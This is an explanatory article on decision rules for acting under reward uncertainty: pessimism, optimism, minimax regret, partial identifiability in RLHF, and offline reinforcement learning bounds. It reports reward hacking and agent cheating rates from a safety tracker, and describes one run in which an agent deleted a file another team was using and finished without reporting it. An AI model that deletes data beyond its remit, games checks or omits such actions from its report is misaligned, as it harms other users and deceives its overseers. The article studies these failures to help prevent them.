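# Optimism and Pessimism as Decision Rules When an AI System's Reward Is Uncertain

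## Reward uncertainty and the rules for acting under it

An AI system faces reward uncertainty when it must act on an incomplete estimate of what people want. Engineers usually express what people want as a reward, a number attached to each outcome, and build the system to maximize it. If two reward functions fit all the feedback people have given but rank the available actions differently, the choice of action depends on a decision rule. A pessimistic rule treats uncertain options as if they were bad, and an optimistic rule treats them as if they were good. Other rules average over the possibilities or minimize the largest possible regret. Statisticians and economists developed most of these rules around 1950, and machine-learning researchers have since adapted them to train AI systems.

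### Where the reward comes from

A policy specifies which action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each action. A chatbot is a policy whose situations are prompts and whose actions are answers. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that use rewards to improve a policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) separates online learning, in which the learner gathers new data by acting, from offline learning, in which it has only a fixed record of past actions. An online learner that overrates an action can discover the error by trying it, which an offline learner cannot do.

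The true reward is the function that scores outcomes as the people concerned would want them scored. Because nobody observes it directly, developers use a reward model, a learned function that estimates the true reward, usually from human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. Developers fit the reward model to these choices so that the wider the gap between two answers' scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring one. They then adjust the policy to get high scores.

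They do not let it chase the score without limit. The model as it stood before this step serves as the reference policy, and a penalty discourages departure from it. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. In the standard form, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take as their starting point, the policy maximises

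expected score − beta × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where beta sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the probability that the reference policy gives to each answer, multiplies it by exp(score / beta), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. An answer that scores higher than another by exactly beta therefore becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to it. The same arithmetic applies to mistakes: an answer that the reward model overrates by five times beta gains a factor of nearly 150 that it has not earned.

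Overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, means pushing a reward model's score up until the true reward falls. Researchers cannot plot the true reward, so in experiments they often use a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. According to Hahami and colleagues, Gao and others showed in 2023 that as training goes on, the policy's score under its own reward model stops tracking its score under the gold one. Typical results are flattery and padding, which raise the reward model's score without improving the answer.

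Agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer, often get their scores from automatic checks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". The checks are a proxy for the intent, as a reward model is a proxy for the true reward.

Current AI agents still have this problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the startup launched in December 2026, lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent told to free space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers' tools reuse, deleted a 9,100 MB file that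 another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The intervals around the rates are wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which has a measured rate of 4.1%, so small differences in rank mean little. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty. Some developers have evidently reduced cheating to a low level on these tasks, while others have not.

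### Error that shrinks and ambiguity that stays

A reward estimate can differ from the true reward because it is based on a small sample. Ten thousand comparisons give a much better idea of what people prefer than ten do. This kind of error shrinks predictably with more data. For a simple average, quadrupling the data halves the typical error.

An estimate can also be wrong because the data are of the wrong kind, and more data of that kind will not correct it. Suppose people judge an agent's work on the build cache by reading its final summary, which lists the space freed but not the files deleted. One candidate reward function rewards only free space. Another also rewards keeping files that other teams need. Both predict the same judgements of the same summaries, so collecting more judgements will not distinguish them. Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited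 data of the given kind are consistent with more than one candidate. The candidates that remain form the feasible set.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study an example from public policy. A government must decide whether to adopt a programme but has trial results only from other countries. It assumes that the programme's effects in two countries differ by at most some multiple of how different the countries are. If the trials show an effect of exactly +1 in the most similar country, and the assumption allows a difference of up to 3, the effect at home lies between −2 and +4. Larger trials abroad could confirm the +1 more precisely but would not narrow this range. That would take a different kind of evidence, such as a trial at home or a better argument about how alike the countries are.

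In practice, a reward model has both problems at once, and neither is visible in its score. A score of 7.2 looks the same whether thousands of relevant comparisons support it or none do.

### Five rules and one table

The build cache is a small worked example, with invented payoffs. Under the candidate reward R1, people care only about free space. Under R2, they also care about other teams' files. The agent has three options. The status quo S leaves the cache to its nightly cleanup, which frees a little space and never touches a file in use. The bold action B deletes the largest files. The hedge H compresses them, which frees less space and slows the other teams down. Regret here means the reward lost compared with the best option under whichever candidate is true.

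| Option | Under R1 | Under R2 | Worst case | Best case | Average at even odds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (status quo) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| B (bold action) | 10 | −3 | −3 | 10 | 3.5 | 5 |
| H (hedge) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

**Maximin** chooses the option with the best worst case over all candidate rewards. The worst cases are 2, −3 and 0, so it picks S. The rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose 1950 decision theory treats the choice as a game in which the decision maker moves first and an opponent who knows the move then selects the most damaging state of the world.

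**Optimism** ranks options by the top of their range. In the table, that is the best case, so B wins with 10. Practical versions of the rule use an upper confidence bound (UCB), the highest value that is still plausible given the data. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to Lai and Robbins, who suggested it in 1985 for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It suits that problem because the optimist sees the payout from each pull, so a disappointing machine's bound falls after a few pulls.

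**Expected value** weights each candidate by its probability and picks the option with the highest average. At even odds, B comes first with 3.5. S is best if R1's probability is below 1/3, H is best between 1/3 and 3/7, and B is best above 3/7. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) note in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* that the axioms of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage imply that a decision maker who obeys them has such probabilities. The axioms do not supply the numbers. Someone with no information can treat all candidates as equally likely, an old rule that philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. Its weakness is that the result depends on how the candidates are listed. If R2 is split into two versions that differ in some detail with no effect on these three options, R1's probability drops from one half to one third. B's average then falls to about 1.3,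 while S and H tie at 2, even though nothing about the cache has changed.

**Minimax regret** chooses the option whose largest regret over all candidates is smallest. If R1 is true, the best available reward is 10, so S loses 8, H loses 4 and B loses nothing. If R2 is true, the best is 2, so B loses 5, H loses 2 and S loses nothing. The largest regrets are 8, 5 and 4, and the rule picks H, provided that the agent must settle on one option and may not draw lots between them. The rule goes back to Leonard Savage, the same Savage whose axioms underpin expected value, and to his criticism of maximin in 1951. Under maximin a forgone gain of 8 counts for nothing. Under minimax regret it counts as a loss like any other. (Reinforcement-learning researchers also use "regret" for a running total, the reward a learner has given up over time compared with the best policy.)

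**Hurwicz's criterion** scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in 1951 for cases where the evidence is too weak to support any probabilities. If *a* is the weight on the best case, *a* = 0 gives maximin and *a* = 1 gives optimism. S scores 2, H scores 6*a* and B scores 13*a* − 3, so S scores highest when *a* is below 1/3, H when it is between 1/3 and 3/7, and B when it is above 3/7.

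Those are the same turning points as for expected value, because with only two candidates, and with R1 the better one for both B and H, the weight does the same work as a probability. Longer lists break the likeness, since Hurwicz's rule ignores everything between the extremes. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reconstructs his argument that ignorance leaves no alternative. It starts from four conditions that look harmless:

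- preferences between options are transitive;
- an option that does at least as well in every state is at least as good;
- it makes no difference which state carries which payoff;
- merging two states makes no difference if neither option distinguishes between them.

Together, the conditions imply that only the best and worst cases can count. So an option that gets a reward of 0, 0 and 10 under three candidate reward functions ties with one that gets 0, 10 and 10, even though the second is never worse and is much better under one candidate. Most people would call that a mistake, but also requiring the better option to win makes the conditions contradict one another. A reader of the post concluded that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the middle cases. This supports averaging, but it doesn't settle where the probabilities should come from.

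The table gives S the same value under R1 and R2, which assumes a common zero. Human comparisons do not establish one, because they reveal only the gaps between scores. Adding 20 to every payoff under R2 changes nobody's preferences, since S is still best under R2 by the same margins. But the worst cases become 2 for S, 10 for B and 6 for H, so maximin switches from S to B. The best cases become 22, 17 and 20, so optimism switches from B to S. Expected value and minimax regret still pick B and H, respectively, because both depend only on gaps. Anyone who applies a worst-case rule to learned rewards must therefore anchor the scale, for instance by giving the status quo the same value under every candidate reward.

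### Two things called pessimism

Writers on AI use "pessimism" both for a confidence bound that tightens as data arrive and for maximin over every conceivable reward. Much of the dispute about pessimism comes from confusing the two.

The confidence bound is the usual meaning in offline reinforcement learning. The learner ranks options by a lower confidence bound (LCB): the average observed reward minus a penalty for thin data. In the simplest version that Chen and colleagues analyse, with *A* options and noise of standard deviation 1, the penalty for an option with *n* observations is

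√(2 log(4*A*/δ) / *n*),

where δ is a small number that sets how cautious the bound is. Only *n* changes as records accumulate, and the penalty falls with its square root.

In the cache example, suppose that R1 is true, that people score past runs after seeing all the consequences, and that their scores are very noisy, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The penalty grows with the noise, and with three options and δ at 0.05 it is about 33 divided by √*n*. If the scores for B average 10, one observation gives B a lower bound of −23, so a pessimist stays with S, which has a known value of 2. After 18 observations the bound reaches 2.2 and the pessimist switches to B. How long this caution lasts depends on the noise and on how many records include B.

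Maximin over every conceivable reward behaves differently. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove, for a broad class of choices between a new policy and the status quo, that maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show. Give the status quo a value of zero and consider any rule that adopts the new policy after sufficiently good results. In some conceivable state of the world, the new policy does harm but good results still sometimes occur by chance, so the rule has a negative expected payoff. A rule that never adopts the new policy scores zero in every state, so its worst case is better. Savage raised this objection to maximin in 1951. Maximin ignores the data even when they could settle the question completely, so the problem does not depend on partial identification.

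A more moderate rule takes the worst case only over candidates that the data have not ruled out. It becomes less cautious as new data eliminate candidates, but this stops under partial identification, when more data of the same kind cannot narrow the set further. In the cache example, judgements of summaries eliminate neither R1 nor R2, so B's worst case remains −3 however many judgements are collected.

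Work on language models adds a further shade of meaning. There, pessimism usually means lowering the reward of answers about which several reward models disagree. Hahami and colleagues derive one formula that covers the range from no caution to complete caution. It replaces an uncertain reward *r* with

−beta × log(average of exp(−*r* / beta)).

This can be read as a contest with an imaginary adversary who shifts probability towards the low rewards and incurs a penalty, proportional to beta, for departing from the stated odds. (This beta was set equal to the strength of the KL penalty for simplicity, but the two play different roles and need not match.) With even odds on R1 and R2 and beta at 100, the adversary has little effect, and B leads H by 3.3 to 3.0, so the choice agrees with expected value. With beta at 10, H leads with 2.6, while B drops to 1.5. With beta at 1, S wins with 2, and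 B falls to −2.3, close to its worst case. A team's report that it used "pessimism" is therefore of little use unless it also gives the strength of the adversary and the candidates included in the average.

Pessimism paralyses a system when it means maximin over every conceivable reward, but not when it means using a lower confidence bound and relevant records keep arriving. The mathematical guarantees that defenders of pessimism cite mostly concern confidence bounds, and they assume that the observed rewards are the true reward plus noise. That assumption can fail if people score the agent's work from summaries that never mention the deleted files. Their scores for B will then average about 10 whether R1 or R2 is true, and the lower bound will rise towards 10 as records accumulate. After enough records, an agent using this bound will be highly confident in its estimate of B's reward and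 will delete the other team's files.

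## What feedback leaves undetermined about the reward

Different kinds of feedback leave different amounts of the reward undetermined, and whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the system will use the reward for.

### Feedback as constraints

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward function. The feasible set contains the reward functions that satisfy every constraint. New feedback can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged.

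Feedback narrows down the possible reward functions only under an assumption about how people produce it. Suppose an engineer demonstrates a task and a system tries to infer the reward from that behaviour, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. If the engineer acts optimally, the true reward must be one under which no other policy earns more than the engineer's. If the engineer's policy may earn up to *t* less than the best policy, more reward functions fit the demonstration.

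People can also compare two trajectories, which are records of everything an agent did in an episode. (For a chatbot, a trajectory can be one answer to one prompt.) If the person never makes mistakes, the preferred trajectory must have at least as high a total reward, which is an inequality. Developers get an equation if they know how often people prefer the second trajectory to the first and assume the Bradley–Terry model, the usual choice in RLHF:

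P(second preferred) = exp(*r*₂) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the total rewards of the two trajectories.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward, even when the data is unlimited.

| Feedback | What it fixes | What unlimited data leave open |
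|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal expert | Which actions are best | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Demonstrations by an expert who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | How much worse each action is in the long run | Any change that keeps those long-run gaps |
| Comparisons without mistakes | The order of trajectories | At least the overall scale of the reward |
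| Comparison probabilities for every pair of trajectory fragments | The gaps between their rewards | Only the rewards of impossible events |

The last two rows show, surprisingly, that people who make mistakes reveal more about the reward than people who don't. Suppose someone always ranks a good result above a fair one and a fair one above a poor one. We can't tell from that order whether a guaranteed fair result is better than an even chance of good or poor. If the person instead picks fair over poor 90% of the time but good over fair only 55% of the time, the gap between fair and poor is much wider than the gap between good and fair, so the guaranteed fair result is better. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the mistakes and on unlimited data. Real datasets also don't contain every pair.

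### Three answers, one of them never compared

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be answers to the same prompt. People prefer *b* to *a* 60% of the time. Nobody has compared *c* with anything.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of preferring *b* to *a* are exp(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)). The observed odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so

*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

Since *r*(*a*) is at least 0, *r*(*b*) must lie between 0.405 and 1. The only constraint on *r*(*c*) is that it lies between 0 and 1. The difference *r*(*c*) − *r*(*b*) can therefore range from −1, when *c* is worth 0 and *b* is worth 1, to 0.595, when *c* is worth 1 and *b* is worth 0.405, so *c* could be far worse than *b* or considerably better.

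More comparisons of *a* and *b* would not narrow the range for *r*(*c*) − *r*(*b*) given above. They reduce the typical error in the estimated gap between *a* and *b*, from about 0.2 after 100 comparisons to about 0.02 after 10,000, but the range is 1.595 wide even when that gap is known exactly.

*ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning from the strength of preferences, restates the classical condition for avoiding this problem. The condition treats each answer as a dot, with an arrow from each winner to every answer it has beaten. The comparisons determine the scores, up to a common constant, if you can follow arrows from any dot to any other. Here *a* and *b* have each beaten the other, but no arrow touches *c*, so the condition fails.

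Most answers that a language model might give are like *c* in that nobody has compared them with anything. A reward model scores them anyway, using features that they share with answers people have compared. The comparisons support these scores only to the extent that the compared answers differed in those features. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) states that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, changing the weights in a direction in which the compared answers never differ leaves every comparison probability the same. For example, if the answers in each pair differ in length but never in accuracy, the weight on accuracy could be anything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies even though the reward behind them is only partially identified.

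### When the ambiguity is harmless

A system may not need to know the reward exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a test for this, which Skalse and colleagues had introduced earlier. Let *f*(*R*) be the data that people would produce if *R* were the true reward, and let *g*(*R*) be the output that the system should then deliver, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

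*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂)

for every pair of reward functions. In words, any two rewards that the data cannot tell apart must call for the same output.

The three answers fail this test, because some feasible rewards make *b* best and others make *c* best. Suppose people compare *c* with *b* and prefer *c* 55% of the time, which puts *r*(*c*) about 0.2 above *r*(*b*). The level of the rewards is still undetermined, and *r*(*c*) could be anywhere from 0.606 to 1. But *c* is the best of the three at every level, so this ambiguity doesn't affect the choice among them. It does matter if the system can also decline to answer and declining has a known reward of 0.8. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same approach when people have several objectives, first characterising the rewards that produce identical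 comparison data and then examining which guarantees hold for all of them.

Skalse and Abate prove that, under the three standard models of expert behavior, the ambiguity left by demonstrations does not prevent a learner from finding an optimal policy in the environment where the expert acted. This guarantee assumes that the model of the expert is correct, and it no longer holds if the environment changes, even slightly.

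Suppose an action has two possible results, which are equally likely where the expert works. One candidate reward gives 1 for either result. A second gives 101 for the first result and −99 for the second, and a third does the reverse. All three average 1, so the expert behaves identically under all of them. If the system then works somewhere the first result has a 51% chance, the averages become 1, 3 and −1. The action now beats an alternative worth 2 only if the second candidate is the true reward.

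This example needs enormous rewards that nearly cancel out. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving one percentage point of probability from one result to the other changes the action's average immediate reward by at most 0.01. The test cannot distinguish this small change from a large one, because it checks only whether the outputs are the same.

### How much the ambiguity costs

Lazzati and Metelli replace this yes-or-no answer with a number. Their example has two actions that matter and two feasible rewards. Under the first reward, action 1 is worth 1 and action 2 is worth 0. Under the second, action 1 is worth 1 − Δ and action 2 is worth 1. The best action differs, so the ambiguity fails the test for any positive Δ. But if Δ is 0.05, a system that always takes action 1 never loses more than 0.05. (They suggest that taking each action half the time would be better still. In fact this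 would lose 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes action 1 with probability 1/(1 + Δ), about 95%, and barely improves on always taking it.)

The general recipe has two steps. For each option *x* that the system could deploy, find its largest loss over all rewards in the feasible set. Then choose the option for which this largest loss is smallest. The resulting number is

min over *x* of max over feasible *r* of loss(*r*, *x*),

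which Lazzati and Metelli call the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the intended use. It is the best guarantee that anyone can give with that feedback. If it is too high, the developers must collect more feedback or accept a weaker kind of guarantee.

For planning, Lazzati and Metelli define loss as regret, so the option they call "robust" is the minimax regret choice, not the maximin choice that many readers will associate with the word. In the build-cache example, with R1 and R2 as the feasible set, minimax regret selects the hedge H, with an uninformativeness of 4, whereas maximin keeps the status quo S.

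Before anyone compares *c* with the other two answers, choosing *b* can lose at most 0.595, while choosing *a* or *c* can lose up to 1. The rule therefore selects *b*, although a lottery between *b* and *c* would lower the worst-case loss further. Maximin also selects *b*, since *b* is worth at least 0.405 and the other two might be worth nothing. A possible loss of 0.595 on a scale from 0 to 1 is still very large, and more comparisons of *a* and *b* would not reduce it.

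### The decision rule inside a single reward

Most reward-learning methods return one reward function that fits the data and then plan as if it were true, without ever computing a feasible set. According to Lazzati and Metelli, the most popular methods for learning from both demonstrations and comparisons work this way, including the 2017 method of Christiano and others, an early form of RLHF. When several rewards fit equally well, the optimiser determines which one the method returns.

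Suppose two teams fit reward models to the same comparisons of *a* and *b*. Both models reproduce the 60% exactly and score *b* at 0.7. One scores *c* at 0.5 and the other at 0.9, because the networks started from different random weights. The first team therefore deploys *b* and the second deploys *c*. The data cannot show that either model is wrong, and neither team has knowingly decided how to treat an untested answer.

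*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) classifies such methods as "best-case". The chosen policy has no regret if the reward the method happened to pick is the true one, but the method guarantees nothing otherwise. A deliberate optimist instead compares upper bounds, and *b* and *c* tie at 1. Because the method picks a reward arbitrarily, it may choose *c* on one run and avoid it on the next, so it does not reliably explore untested answers as an optimist would, or avoid them as a pessimist would.

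Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the possible error with a simulated driver, Alice, who has preferences over objects on a three-lane road. The task is to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. Six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, are consistent with values from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, can be off by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary feasible reward could be off by as much as 1.64, if it fell at one end of the range and the true value was at the other. The true value in the simulation was 0.39.

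For estimates of this kind, the midpoint can at best halve the worst error, but in planning the gain can be much larger. If an expert demonstrates an optimal policy, the feasible set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. A method that picks this reward may return any policy, including the worst one. Copying the expert in the same environment has no regret under any feasible reward.

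This approach also excludes some choices. In the cache example, B is best under R1 and S is best under R2, so a method that plans with either candidate will never choose H, even though H has the smallest worst-case regret. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that the reward that leads to the minimax-regret choice can lie outside the feasible set.

### What shrinks the set, and at what price

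A second kind of feedback helps if it excludes rewards that the first kind allows. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity when neither source already contains all the information in the other. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so varying the environment may be more useful. Suppose an engineer deletes the largest files in a cache that nobody else is using, which is the best action under both R1 and R2. If the same engineer leaves the large files alone in a cache that other teams are using, the second demonstration excludes R1.

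*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) builds on this idea. It combines demonstrations, comparisons and decisions about whether to switch a robot off, and selects both the environments and the feedback to constrain the reward. Poor demonstrations can also constrain the reward. If an expert is known to lose at most *t* compared with a better expert, we can rule out any reward under which the loss would be greater than *t*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) cites earlier work in which such demonstrations shrank the feasible set, and studies the case where no demonstrator is optimal.

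*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes each answer's reward by a mean and a standard deviation. Comparisons between answers cannot determine either quantity, because adding the same constant to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, changes no preference probability. Two further judgements of each answer on its own, which the paper calls anchors, determine both quantities for the kinds of answers that the data cover.

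When new feedback is unavailable, developers can shrink the set of feasible rewards by making stronger assumptions. Lazzati and Metelli discuss someone who demonstrates safe driving. Assuming that this driver is optimal, rather than close to optimal, leaves fewer feasible rewards, so it can only lower the computed worst-case loss. But if the assumption is false, it introduces an error that the developers cannot measure.

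Even the limits of 0 and 1 in the three-answer example are an assumption of this kind. Without some limit, *c* could be better or worse than *b* by any amount, and the worst-case regret of choosing either would be infinite. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a maximum gap of 1 means no answer can beat another more than 73% of the time. If nine people in ten would prefer *c* to *b*, the true gap is about 2.2, and a system that chooses *b* loses far more than the supposed maximum of 0.595.

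The result also depends on the assumed model of human choice. The usual formula has a parameter for how sharply people respond to differences in reward, and the example sets it to 1. If the right value is 2, the same 60% implies a gap between *a* and *b* of only 0.203, and *c* could be better than *b* by as much as 0.797. Skalse and Abate find that in learning from demonstrations, an error in the corresponding parameter rescales the reward but leaves the ranking of policies intact. Other errors are more serious. The assumption that a demonstrator is optimal is not robust to any misspecification under their definition. Even a slightly wrong assumption about how much the demonstrator discounts later rewards, or about what the available actions lead to, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The true reward may then lie outside the feasible set, in which case the actual loss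 could exceed the computed worst case.

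## The case for pessimism when the data are fixed

Developers often have to choose a policy from records that they cannot add to. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the examples of clinical trials and online education, where an untested policy could harm patients or students and it is hard to build a simulator that predicts people accurately. A team that optimises a chatbot against a finished set of human comparisons is in much the same position. In these cases, even someone who cares only about average reward has a statistical reason to be pessimistic and lower uncertain estimates. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and developers with fixed data cannot collect more to correct the mistake.

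### Choosing the highest estimate

In a bandit problem, a learner chooses among slot machines, called arms, whose average payouts are unknown. Suppose there are two arms, and every payout has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Arm 1 has a true mean of 1 and 100 recorded pulls. Arm 2 has a true mean of 0 and one recorded pull. The learner sees only this record and must commit to one arm.

The obvious method is to pick the arm with the higher sample mean. Arm 1's sample mean is typically off by 0.1, but arm 2's is typically off by 1 because it comes from a single pull, so arm 2 comes out ahead about 16% of the time. More records of arm 1 would hardly help, because arm 2's one payout would exceed even arm 1's true mean 15.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues use this example to prove that as long as arm 2 has only one pull, the expected loss stays above 0.075 however long the record grows.

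Each sample mean is unbiased on its own, but choosing between them introduces a bias. Over many repetitions, the chosen arm's sample mean averages 1.08, while its true mean averages only 0.84. In the repetitions where the learner wrongly picks arm 2, that arm's estimate averages about 1.5, so the mistakes look better than the correct choices. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, identify this bias as the "optimizer's curse", a known problem in decision analysis. They add that, with a limited sample, only an evaluation method that is biased downwards can reduce it.

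The curse gets worse as the number of poorly sampled options grows. With ten arms like arm 2 instead of one, at least one of them beats arm 1 about 82% of the time. A language model has far more than ten poorly sampled answers to choose from.

An optimistic learner needs later pulls to discover that it has overrated an arm. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that without new data, optimism leads to policies that confidently choose poorly supported actions. In the two-armed example, a learner that adds 2.716/√*n* to each sample mean, where *n* is the number of pulls, picks the wrong arm 92% of the time.

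### Subtracting the uncertainty

The LCB algorithm subtracts that margin instead of adding it. With two arms and δ at 0.2, the penalty formula given earlier has a constant of 2.716, which lowers arm 1's average by 0.27 and arm 2's by 2.72. Arm 2 wins only if its single payout exceeds arm 1's average by more than 2.44. That would take a fluke of 3.4 standard deviations, which happens about 0.03% of the time. With ten arms like arm 2, the margin widens to 3.284/√*n*, and the error rate is still only about 0.04%. This result depends on the worse arm having less data, and the same rule does badly if arm 2 is the better one.

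The general proof takes three steps. Let *r*(*a*) be the true mean of arm *a*, *b*(*a*) its penalty, and LCB(*a*) its sample mean minus *b*(*a*). Suppose that every sample mean is within its penalty of the truth. Then

*r*(best) ≤ LCB(best) + 2*b*(best) ≤ LCB(chosen) + 2*b*(best) ≤ *r*(chosen) + 2*b*(best).

The first step holds because the best arm's true mean is at most one penalty above its sample mean, which is one penalty above its lower bound. The second holds because the algorithm chose the arm with the highest lower bound. The third holds because a valid lower bound never exceeds the true mean. The loss is therefore at most 2*b*(best), which depends only on the best arm's penalty. In the example, 2*b*(best) is 0.54, less than the gap of 1 between the arms, so the algorithm picks arm 1 whenever the bounds hold.

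Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, express this in terms of how the data arose. If the best arm makes up a share μ of the recorded pulls, they define the coverage coefficient C* as 1/μ. In the version that Chen and colleagues prove, with *N* records, *A* arms and enough data, the loss is at most

4 √(C* log(4*A*/δ) / *N*)

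with probability at least 1 − δ. Take ten arms, 10,000 records and δ at 0.05. If half the records are of the best arm, C* is 2 and the bound is 0.15. If only 1% are, C* is 100 and the bound is 1.03, which says nothing when mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. Restoring the bound of 0.15 would take 500,000 records. The algorithm does not need to know C*, so nobody has to judge in advance how good the data are.

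Rashidinejad and colleagues also show that choosing the arm with the highest sample mean can do badly even on good data. In some problems with 500 or more records, this method loses nearly 0.3 on average even though at least 91% of the records are of the best arm. They also prove that when C* is at least 2, no method can improve on the LCB algorithm's worst case by more than a logarithmic factor, a property called minimax optimality. This result compares methods on records that cover the best arm to a stated degree. If the comparison instead fixes the number of pulls and lets any arm be best, optimistic rules are minimax optimal too.

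When the best arm makes up more than half the records, picking the most frequently pulled arm, whatever its payouts, beats the LCB algorithm. The error of this simpler method shrinks exponentially with the number of records. This method fails completely when C* is above 2, and no setting of the LCB penalty is optimal in both cases. However, in problems with at least two contexts, such as different prompts or patients, the LCB algorithm is optimal for every C*, up to logarithmic factors.

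### Planning over several steps

An agent's actions also affect which situations it meets later, so an overestimate at a late step can distort earlier choices. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the lower bound to such tasks with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It starts at the last step of the task and works backwards. At each step it does the following:

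1. It estimates the value of every action in every situation, by averaging or regression on the recorded reward plus the value already computed for the situation that came next.
2. It computes a penalty for each estimate. The penalty must be large enough that, with high probability, it exceeds the error of every such estimate at once.
3. It subtracts the penalty and limits the result to the range that is possible for the remaining steps.
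4. It picks the action with the highest result in each situation and passes that value back to the step before.

In the simplest case, the penalty shrinks as the number of matching records grows, much as it does in the bandit. When values are a weighted sum of features, the penalty is large for combinations of features that are rare in the data. Online algorithms add the same expression as a bonus for exploring.

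Suppose a task has two steps and gives a reward only at the second. Going left leads to room X, where the best action has 400 records and an average reward of 0.7. Going right leads to room Y, where the best action has 4 records and an average of 0.9. Subtracting a penalty of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of records, gives lower bounds of 0.65 in X and 0.40 in Y. Both first moves have 100 records and lose a further 0.1, so left scores 0.55 and right scores 0.30. A pessimistic planner goes left, while a planner without penalties goes right and expects 0.9. Although both first moves have the same number of records, right scores lower because the best action in Y has only 4.

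Jin and colleagues explain the benefit by splitting the loss of any such method into three parts. Let *e* be the error of an estimate at one step, meaning the estimate minus the value that a correct calculation would give from the same next-step values. Then

loss = (sum of *e* along the learned policy's path) − (sum of *e* along the best policy's path) + (optimisation error).

The optimisation error compares the estimated values of the best policy's actions with those of the actions the method picked. It is never positive when the method picks the highest estimate. The middle term, which Jin and colleagues call intrinsic uncertainty, concerns the best policy, which depends on the problem and not on the data. In the bandit, this term is zero on average if the estimates are unbiased. The first term is the dangerous one because the learned policy depends on the same data as the errors, so it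 tends to favour actions whose errors are large and positive. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation.

In the two-armed bandit, the terms have these average values:

| Part of the loss | Highest sample mean | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimate of the chosen arm | 0.24 | −0.27 |
| Underestimate of the best arm | 0 | 0.27 |
| Optimisation error | −0.08 | about 0 |
| Total loss | 0.16 | 0.0003 |

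A valid penalty keeps every estimate at or below the correct value, so the first term, spurious correlation, cannot add to the loss. The penalty also causes the algorithm to underestimate the best policy, by at most twice that policy's penalty at each step. Jin and colleagues therefore bound the whole loss by twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the intrinsic uncertainty in the worst case. Their upper and lower bounds differ by factors that depend on the number of features and steps. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) attributes part of this gap to their lower bound, which is too low by a factor of the square root of the number of features.

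### Why one good policy is enough

Before this work, guarantees for offline learning usually required the data to cover every policy that the learner might consider. A method that picks the option with the highest estimated value needs this coverage, because even one option with too little data can be overestimated and chosen. Jiang and Xie give an example in which no dataset of practical size could meet the requirement. If a task branches like a tree, with two actions at each of 20 steps, it has over a million paths. However the developers spread their records, at least one path receives less than a millionth of them.

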